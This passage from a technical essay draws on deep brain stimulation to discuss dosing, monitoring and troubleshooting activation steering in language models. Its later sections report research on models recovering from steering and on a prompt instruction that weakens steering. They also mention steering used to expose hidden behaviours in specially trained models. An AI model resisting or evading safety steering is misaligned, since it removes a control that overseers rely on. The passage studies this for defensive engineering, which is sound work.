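With $r_0 = 2$, $k = 1$ and $G = 0.5$, the doses are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, which is twice the dose based on the original reading. With $G = 1$, they are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and they keep growing until something stops them. If $k$ is negative, as it should be, steering lowers the reading and the dose settles below its starting value.

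DSAS provides some evidence that k is often negative in practice. Its probes are trained on unsteered activations but applied to activations already steered at earlier layers. When that earlier steering has moved an activation away from toxic text, the next probe's output falls, and so does the dose. A version trained on steered activations did about as well, so the mismatch seems to have done little harm. This is reassuring for toxicity in three small models, but k could still be positive for another behaviour.

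A negative k can mislead engineers too. If the steering vector overlaps with the probe's direction, steering lowers the reading even when the model's behaviour doesn't change. Capping is the extreme case because it sets the projection to τ directly. A good reading after capping is therefore no evidence that the behaviour has improved, so the engineer has to judge the model's answers separately.

### Testing the sensor and limiting the dose

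An adaptive method therefore needs three safeguards that a fixed dose does not.

The first is a separate test of the sensor. With the controller switched off, the engineer should record the probe's readings on the kinds of input the product will receive, including long conversations and work with software tools, and check how often it is wrong at the chosen threshold. The engineer should then measure k directly by applying several fixed doses and seeing whether the reading rises or falls, much as clinicians in ADAPT-PD measured beta power at both amplitude limits. The test should also include unfamiliar examples, on which the probe may be less accurate. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, probes that read steered activations to predict whether steering would succeed scored roughly 9 to 13 points out of 100 lower on unfamiliar concepts.

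The second is a maximum dose that is safe even when the sensor is wrong. To test a proposed maximum, the engineer should hold the coefficient there for every input, including those that need no steering, and run all the tests for preserved behaviours. Babu and colleagues limited their PID to coefficients between 0 and 20, but under speed steering the arm completed only 1.8% of its tasks when the coefficient was held at 20. A sensor stuck at "too slow" could have kept it there. For speed, a maximum of 5 would have passed this test and 10 would have failed.

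With this safeguard, adaptive steering can reduce or skip the dose for inputs that need little or no steering, but it can't give difficult inputs an unusually high dose. In the example of the two prompts, the first produces nonsense above 5 and the second needs at least 7, so a maximum that is safe for both is too low for the second. An engineer who wants to exceed that maximum for difficult inputs needs much stronger evidence that the sensor reliably distinguishes them from the others.

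The third is a fixed fallback setting, which the engineer has already tested as thoroughly as any other. The software should switch to it when readings leave the range seen in testing or when the dose stays at its maximum unusually long. Existing methods handle a poor probe in different ways. *RAPTOR* (2026) can skip steering at any layer where the probe was too inaccurate in testing. DSAS can do the same, but by default a probe that has learned nothing outputs about 0.5, so every input gets about half the dose. Whether skipping steering or giving half the dose is safer depends on whether the unsteered model or the steered one would do more harm.

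Adaptive methods should also be compared with a well-chosen fixed setting. ADAPT-PD compared adaptive stimulation with continuous settings that already worked well, and the advantage was modest. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which used prompts instead of steering, found that reminding a model of its role only when a monitor detected drift kept it no more stable than reminding it on a fixed schedule, and required at least as many reminders. If an adaptive method can't beat a well-chosen constant dose, the engineer should use the constant dose because it doesn't depend on a sensor that can fail.

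## Following the intervention over time and finding why it fails

A dose that is right at release can be wrong a year later. Illnesses progress, batteries run down, and developers replace a model or the software that runs it. Some effects also appear only after the first tests have ended. Clinicians and engineers therefore need to retest at planned times and have a method for finding the fault when results get worse.

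### Why one early test misleads

Clinicians can judge the effect of stimulation on wrist rigidity within seconds, but other symptoms respond much more slowly. In dystonia, muscles contract involuntarily and twist the body into abnormal postures. Stimulating the globus pallidus internus often eases jerking movements within minutes, but fixed postures can take several months to improve, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders*. A clinician who judged each contact by the patient's posture on the first day might conclude that none of them worked.

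Obsessive-compulsive disorder can take even longer to respond to stimulation. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* describes nine patients. Six reached remission at some point, but only two of those six did so within a year. The study was small and had no sham group, so some of the late improvement may have come from something other than the stimulation.

An early test can also make stimulation look more effective than it is, because inserting the lead can itself improve symptoms. This benefit usually fades within about two weeks, but it can last longer. In one study of Parkinson's disease, patients still had more good hours three months after surgery, although nobody had switched their stimulators on.

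Even a later test can mislead if nobody checks that the device is still working. *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient After Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man whose symptom score fell from 22 to 3 after three months on his final settings. At a routine check nine months after surgery, his psychiatrist found that the battery was flat and had been for some time. The man was still well, and without the check his doctors would have attributed this to ongoing stimulation. The earlier stimulation may have had a lasting effect, or his recovery may have had another cause.

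### Doses that rise over time

*Sustained Therapeutic Benefits Using Image‐Guided Programming at Activation of Deep Brain Stimulation* (Aldred, Zesiewicz and colleagues, 2025) followed 57 people with Parkinson's disease whose clinicians had used image-guided software to choose the first settings. After six months, the patients' motor scores off medication were 55% better than before surgery, and after a year they were 45% better. In computer models of 36 leads in 21 patients, the volume of tissue activated by the current grew by 53% on average over that year, mostly because clinicians gradually raised the amplitude or the pulse width.

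The benefit shrank somewhat while the dose grew. Aldred and colleagues suggest that this happened because the illness had progressed or because doctors had changed the patients' drugs. The study had no comparison group, and the number of patients with motor scores fell from 45 at six months to 37 at a year, so it cannot show whether either explanation is right. Boston Scientific, which makes the stimulator, funded the study and employs four of its authors.

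The study nevertheless describes the stimulated region as stable, because the first and last volumes overlapped by 92%. It calculates the overlap of volumes A and B as

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,\,|B|)},$$

which is 100% whenever the smaller volume lies entirely inside the larger one. The Dice coefficient, described earlier, would give a lower figure. If the first volume is 1, the last is 1.53 and they share 0.92, then

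$$D = \frac{2\times 0.92}{1+1.53} \approx 0.73.$$

Aldred and colleagues say they chose their measure to find out whether the site had changed, and it is reasonable for that purpose. But a reader who sees only "92%" could easily miss that the dose had increased by half. Follow-up records should give the site and the dose separately, for both patients and networks.

### Tolerance or a worsening illness

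Stimulation of the thalamus often controls tremor well at first but less well after some years. One possible reason is that the illness gets worse. Another is that the brain responds less to the same current, which is called tolerance or habituation. Peters and Tisch (2021), in *Habituation After Deep Brain Stimulation in Tremor Syndromes*, explain how researchers try to tell the two apart by scoring tremor with the stimulator on and off. The scores in the table are invented, and higher scores mean worse tremor.

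| Time | Stimulator off | Stimulator on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Year 6, if the illness has progressed | 52 | 28 | 24 |
| Year 6, if tolerance has developed | 40 | 28 | 12 |

Both explanations fit the patient's score of 28 in year 6 with the stimulator on, so only the test with it off can distinguish them.

The studies that Peters and Tisch compare express the difference between the scores with the stimulator on and off as a percentage of the off score. In the table, progression alone would lower this percentage from 60% to 46%, which could be mistaken for partial tolerance. Of seven long-term studies of essential tremor that measured both scores at more than one time, six found that the effect of stimulation had shrunk, with losses of 4 to 42%.

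Several things can distort these figures. When stimulation stops, tremor can temporarily become worse than it would be without treatment. If researchers score it during this rebound, stimulation looks more effective than it is, which can hide tolerance. Researchers in these studies waited between 30 minutes and a whole night before scoring. The benefit from inserting the lead also fades, which raises the score with the stimulator off and looks like the disease progressing. In five of the studies, between 24 and 59% of the patients dropped out or were excluded, often because their tremor was getting worse.

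Other comparisons are no clearer. *Management of essential tremor deep brain stimulation-induced side effects* cites one study that found tolerance in 73% of patients and another in which people who had never had DBS got worse at a similar rate to those who had.

The distinction matters for treatment, because a higher current may give a patient with tolerance only brief relief. In one study, clinicians reduced patients' tremor by optimising the stimulator settings, but the improvement was gone ten weeks later. Very high currents can also cause unsteadiness and slurred speech, and a clinician who mistakes these side effects for disease progression may raise the current again.

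### What happens when stimulation stops

Switching the stimulator off is informative, but for some patients it is dangerous. *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes* (Pötter-Nerger, Löhle and Höglinger, 2024), a German guideline, describes a withdrawal syndrome in people who have had DBS for Parkinson's disease for a long time. Within hours or days of the device failing, they become severely slow and stiff and develop a fever. Drugs alone do not help, but patients can recover if doctors restore stimulation quickly. The cases collected in *Parkinsonism-Hyperpyrexia Syndrome* include two patients who died after doctors did not replace their infected generators, and one who died after a late replacement.

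Case reports tend to describe the worst outcomes, so they cannot show how common the syndrome is. *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson’s Disease Patients* (Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 patients with DBS. The battery had run out in 28 of them, and three of those 28 needed intensive care. The paper gives the risk as 1.4%, or three out of 210. But only the 28 patients whose stimulation stopped could have had withdrawal, so a more useful figure is three out of 28, or 11% (95% confidence interval about 2 to 28%).

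In dystonia, the danger is usually smaller, but a short test can mislead. *Reappearance of Symptoms after GPi‐DBS Discontinuation in Cervical Dystonia* found that some symptoms came back at once and patients returned to their preoperative level within two days. In an earlier study, symptoms returned within ten minutes and did not worsen over the next five hours, but the researchers would have missed any later decline. *Long-Term Clinical Outcome of Internal Globus Pallidus Deep Brain Stimulation for Dystonia* describes five exceptions, patients who kept their benefit after stimulation ended, typically after more than six years of treatment.

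An engineer can avoid this risk by switching steering off in a test copy of the model. Steering does not change the weights, so the network cannot come to depend on it as a brain might. But within a conversation, the effects can outlast the steering. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), researchers steered a model toward refusal at only the last token of the prompt. The model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse, although the steering had already ended.

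The words themselves probably cause most of this effect. *VERS* (2026) reran 789 steered answers through a model without steering, keeping every word the same, and found that the stored activations from steered tokens had very little influence on later ones. The two experiments used different kinds of steering, so this is only a likely explanation. In any case, a test with steering off should start from a fresh conversation, because earlier steered answers would influence the model.

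### Why DBS fails in patients referred to specialists

The best-known study of DBS failures is *Management of referred deep brain stimulation failures* (2005), by Michael Okun and colleagues. Over two years, 41 patients who had all received their implants at other hospitals and were unhappy with the results came to two expert centres in Florida and New York. Specialists there reviewed each patient's diagnosis, scans, drugs and stimulator settings.

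Eight years later, *Retrospective review of factors leading to dissatisfaction* (Farris and Giroux, 2013) reported on 50 patients with Parkinson's disease at a clinic in Colorado, who had received their implants between 4 and 68 months earlier. The table compares the two series. The count of wrong diagnoses in the first series comes from *Deep Brain Stimulation Failures Often Preventable*, MDedge's report of a talk by Okun.

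| Finding | 2005 series (41 patients) | 2013 series (50 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced leads | 46% | 8% |
| Poor stimulation settings | 37% | 52% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 24% | – |
| Unsuitable for DBS | – | 10% |
| Hardware failure or infection | 15% | 8% |
| Progression of the disease | – | 16% |
| Results already as good as expected | – | 6% |

In the 2005 series, one patient could have several problems, whereas Farris and Giroux gave each patient one main cause. They also state that 24% of patients had hardware damage, but the figure in the table is 8%. Their causes add up to 100% with the 8% figure, so the 24% may include patients whose damaged wires were not the main problem.

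Many of these failures were reversible. In the 2005 series, 21 patients (51%) eventually did well, six improved modestly and 14 did not improve. All 15 patients with inadequate programming improved significantly once the specialists corrected it, and seven improved after surgeons replaced their leads. Changes in medication helped 30 patients. Farris and Giroux judged that 74% of their patients had a reversible problem.

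Farris and Giroux found that walking, balance and speech improved in 22 patients after reprogramming, mostly because clinicians reduced the spread of current into the internal capsule. Some of these patients' earlier decline, which doctors often take as a sign that the disease has progressed, was therefore a side effect of the treatment. Farris and Giroux suspect that clinicians had kept adjusting the settings over the years and ended up overstimulating.

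These percentages come from two series that include only dissatisfied patients who reached a specialist, so they do not show how often DBS fails. The series leave out patients whose own doctors solved the problem and patients who gave up. Over 90% of DBS patients report a meaningful improvement, according to *Framework for Approaching Patients with Suboptimal Deep Brain Stimulation Therapy Response* (Talati, Spindler and Halpern, 2026). Referral patterns may also partly explain why misplaced leads were almost six times as common in one series as in the other.

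Surgical records cover many more patients but give less detail. *An unexpectedly high rate of revisions and removals in deep brain stimulation* used two databases to count over 28,000 operations on DBS electrodes in the United States between 2004 and 2013. Revisions and removals made up 15.2% of the operations in one database and 34.0% in the other. These are shares of operations rather than patients, and correspond to about 18 and 52 revisions or removals for every 100 first placements. Poor targeting or lack of benefit may explain up to 48.5% of the revisions.

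Moving a misplaced lead often works. *Accurate Repositioning of Deep Brain Stimulation Electrodes May Preserve Clinical Efficacy* cites a series in which 17 of 19 patients improved after the move. But a correctly placed lead can also fail. *Comparison of Globus Pallidus Interna and Subthalamic Nucleus in Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a trial in which 8 of 65 patients with leads in the globus pallidus had a second operation at the subthalamic nucleus because they had not benefited. Five of the eight had leads in the right place, so the planned target itself had not worked for them.

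### Steering over long answers and conversations

Most tests of steering use one short question and one answer, so they resemble a test of wrist rigidity more than a year of follow-up. Results from longer use are mixed and vary by method.

*VERS* steered a reasoning model to express less doubt on 120 mathematics problems, with answers of up to 6,144 tokens. The effect did not fade over the course of an answer, and the text became less repetitive. But *VERS* steered only at paragraph breaks, which made up 3 to 5% of the tokens, so methods that steer every token may behave differently. All but nine of the problems were at school level, so the test also included few of the hardest ones.

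Steering seems to be harder in conversations. *DIAL* (2026) tested a trained steering method on conversations of ten requests and compared the answers with those to the same requests asked alone. From the second turn on, the score was 0.65 points lower in conversation, a large drop on a scale from 0 to 2. Using the same requests both ways rules out harder requests as the cause. The method was trained only on single answers, which may explain part of the drop.

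Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by removing topic and writing style from the steering vector. In their own test, their method still scored 80% on a combined measure of concept and fluency over 20 turns, while other steering methods drifted. By the end, it did about as well as a system prompt.

Damage from steering can also build up over a conversation. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, two copies of a model talked to each other for five or ten turns, with one copy steered toward honesty or compassion. Steering at a constant strength made that copy repeat itself a lot, within its answers and from one turn to the next. Two methods that steered only the tokens that needed it caused much less repetition and kept the intended trait. All conversations become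 more repetitive as they get longer, so the researchers also measured unsteered ones.

### Steering after a model changes

Developers often train a model further after release. The new version's activations usually have the same number of dimensions, so a vector made for the old version will load without an error even if it no longer works.

There is some good evidence that directions survive further training. As described earlier, vectors for mathematical reasoning kept much of their benefit when researchers swapped them between related models. The study of honesty and compassion took an honesty direction from the original model and used it to restore honesty in a version that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Steering with the same direction also doubled the rate at which investigators discovered hidden behaviours in specially trained models.

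The right dose may still change. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of examples and recalibrated the steering strength for each. This does not prove that the old strengths would have failed, but recalibrating is a sensible precaution. An engineer could keep the vector as a starting point and measure both thresholds again.

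### Models that recover while steering continues

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether models can resist steering by asking five of them to explain simple things, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them toward an unrelated topic. In one answer, Llama-3.3-70B began by discussing body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well. The steering was active the whole time, and the second attempt still included an irrelevant law from optics.

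Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved this way in 3.8% of its answers, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The count misses any recovery that the model did not put into words. The researchers also could not tell whether the largest model did better because of its size, its design or its training.

A model can detect that its answer has derailed just by reading its own text, so a restart does not show that it has detected the steering. When the researchers gave the opening of a derailed answer to the same model without steering, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. With steering, it restarted in 2 to 3% of cases, and about 50% of those restarts succeeded.

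Reading its own text explains less of what happens afterwards. The researchers scored how well the steered model stayed on topic in three situations.

| Text before the scored part | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| An ordinary passage on the right topic | 30.4 |
| The model's own derailed answer and restart | 54.5 |

The ordinary passage produced about half the improvement. The rest may come from internal resistance to the steering, or the model's correction may just be a stronger reminder of the question than an ordinary passage.

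Some models can also report an injected concept when researchers ask about it. Detecting an injection and resisting it are separate abilities, and neither shows that a model would resist steering meant to make it safer. McKenzie and colleagues steered models away from the user's question, which gave the models an obvious reason to correct themselves. A model steered to be less sycophantic still answers the question, so it lacks that reason.

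When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of answers with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. A developer who adds a similar instruction to a system prompt for unrelated reasons could weaken the steering without realising it.

### The forecast that steering will stop working

The online essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* makes a much stronger prediction. It argues that capable models will recover from weak steering and become incoherent under strong steering, until no usable dose is left between the two, which would mean the therapeutic window had closed.

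The essay's own test was a small attempt to make Gemma 3 models of several sizes call a caracara, which is a falcon, an owl. The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence. The smaller models answered "owl" at some doses, while the larger ones became incoherent without first giving that answer. On two more factual questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the range of doses that produced a coherent wrong answer also narrowed as model size increased.

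This is weak evidence for the forecast. A vector from a single pair of words can easily be poor, and the author says that forcing a specific false fact may be unusually hard. One commenter reported testing a different method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters and seeing no clear limit. The honesty experiments also worked on Llama-3.3-70B, the model that restarted most often.

So far, researchers have measured occasional recovery in one large model and a shrinking window for one crude kind of vector. The claim that steering will fail on future models is still a prediction. Engineers can test it by recording the threshold ratio for the same behaviour in each new model. If the ratio keeps falling toward 1 even with good vectors, they should stop relying on steering for that behaviour.

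### A follow-up schedule

The schedule below is a proposal. Nobody appears to have compared different intervals for steered models, so the monthly test is a judgment. A developer with many users or serious risks might test every week.

| When | What to test |
|---|---|
| Baseline, before steering | The unsteered model on every measure in the indication |
| Release | The steered model on the same measures, plus long answers and conversations of at least 20 turns |
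| Every time the software starts | Whether the activations change by exactly αv at the right layer and tokens |
| Every month | A fixed set of questions and a fresh sample of users' conversations, each with steering on and off |
| After any change to the weights, the system prompt or the serving software | Everything in the release test, including both thresholds |

The monthly test needs both a fixed set of questions and a fresh sample of user requests because they detect different changes. If the model always picks its most probable next token, the fixed questions should give nearly the same answers every month. A clear change in those answers means something in the system is different, even if nobody recorded an update. The fresh sample shows whether users have started to ask for things the original tests did not cover.

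Results from the fresh sample will vary by chance. Suppose that the steered model gives up 13% of its correct answers when users object, and that each sample contains 400 such objections. The 95% margin for the difference between two months is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.13\times 0.87}{400}} \approx 0.047,$$

or 4.7 percentage points. If the engineer treats every larger change as a fault, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 comparisons is roughly $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. A second sample should therefore confirm the change before anyone adjusts the steering.

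The full retest is worthwhile even after a small edit to the prompt, because one sentence can matter a great deal, as it did in the experiment with the "back on track" instruction. Adaptive methods need their sensor thresholds checked at the same time.

### Finding the fault

When a result gets worse, an engineer should find out what has changed before raising the dose. Many of Farris and Giroux's patients needed less stimulation. The engineer should start with steering switched off, then check the software, the vector, the layer, the dose and finally the indication. Each check depends on the ones before it. For example, comparing layers means little if the software is adding the wrong vector.

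In the invented example from the section on doses, the engineer steers at layer 16 with α = 4, and the model gives up 13% of its correct answers instead of 42%. The developer then installs a new version of the model without changing the steering. At the retest, the rate has risen to 31%, above the limit of 20%.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Steering off | The new version gives up 42%, the same as the old one |
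| Software | α = 0 changes nothing, and α = 4 changes the activations by exactly 4v |
| Vector | The old vector has a held-out AUROC of 0.81 and a cosine of 0.96 with a newly built one |
| Layer | Layer 16 still has a wider window than the two next-best layers, but its thresholds have moved from 3 and 6 to 6 and 12 |
| Dose | The median size of the activations has doubled from 20 to 40 |

The first check works like the comparison for tremor. The unsteered rate is unchanged, so the new version is no more sycophantic than the old one. The steering has become weaker and now lowers the rate by 11 percentage points instead of 29. If the unsteered rate had risen to 60%, the problem would have been a more sycophantic model. At an unsteered rate of 18%, the new version would have met the requirement without steering, and the engineer could have turned it off.

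The next three checks find nothing wrong with the software, the vector or the choice of layer. The dose explains the result, because the push at α = 4 has fallen from 20% to 10% of the size of the activations. When the old version received a 10% push, at α = 2, it also gave up 31%.

Doubling α to 8 restores the original proportion and should bring the rate back to about 13%. The threshold ratio is still 2, so the margin for error is no smaller than before. The engineer then has to repeat the release tests at α = 8, because the new version may have side effects that the old one did not have.

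Raising α would also have worked here, but only by luck. If the software had instead been steering only half of the tokens, a higher α might have restored the average result while pushing those tokens far too hard.

If no dose had worked at any layer, the engineer would have had to ask whether the behaviour was still a good target for steering. Talati and colleagues start with this question by confirming the diagnosis and the goal of surgery. Their order suits their patients, whose settings a specialist has already optimised and who may be facing another brain operation. An engineer can check the software in minutes but may need weeks to decide whether to steer at all, so it makes sense to leave that question until last, unless the test with steering off has already answered it.
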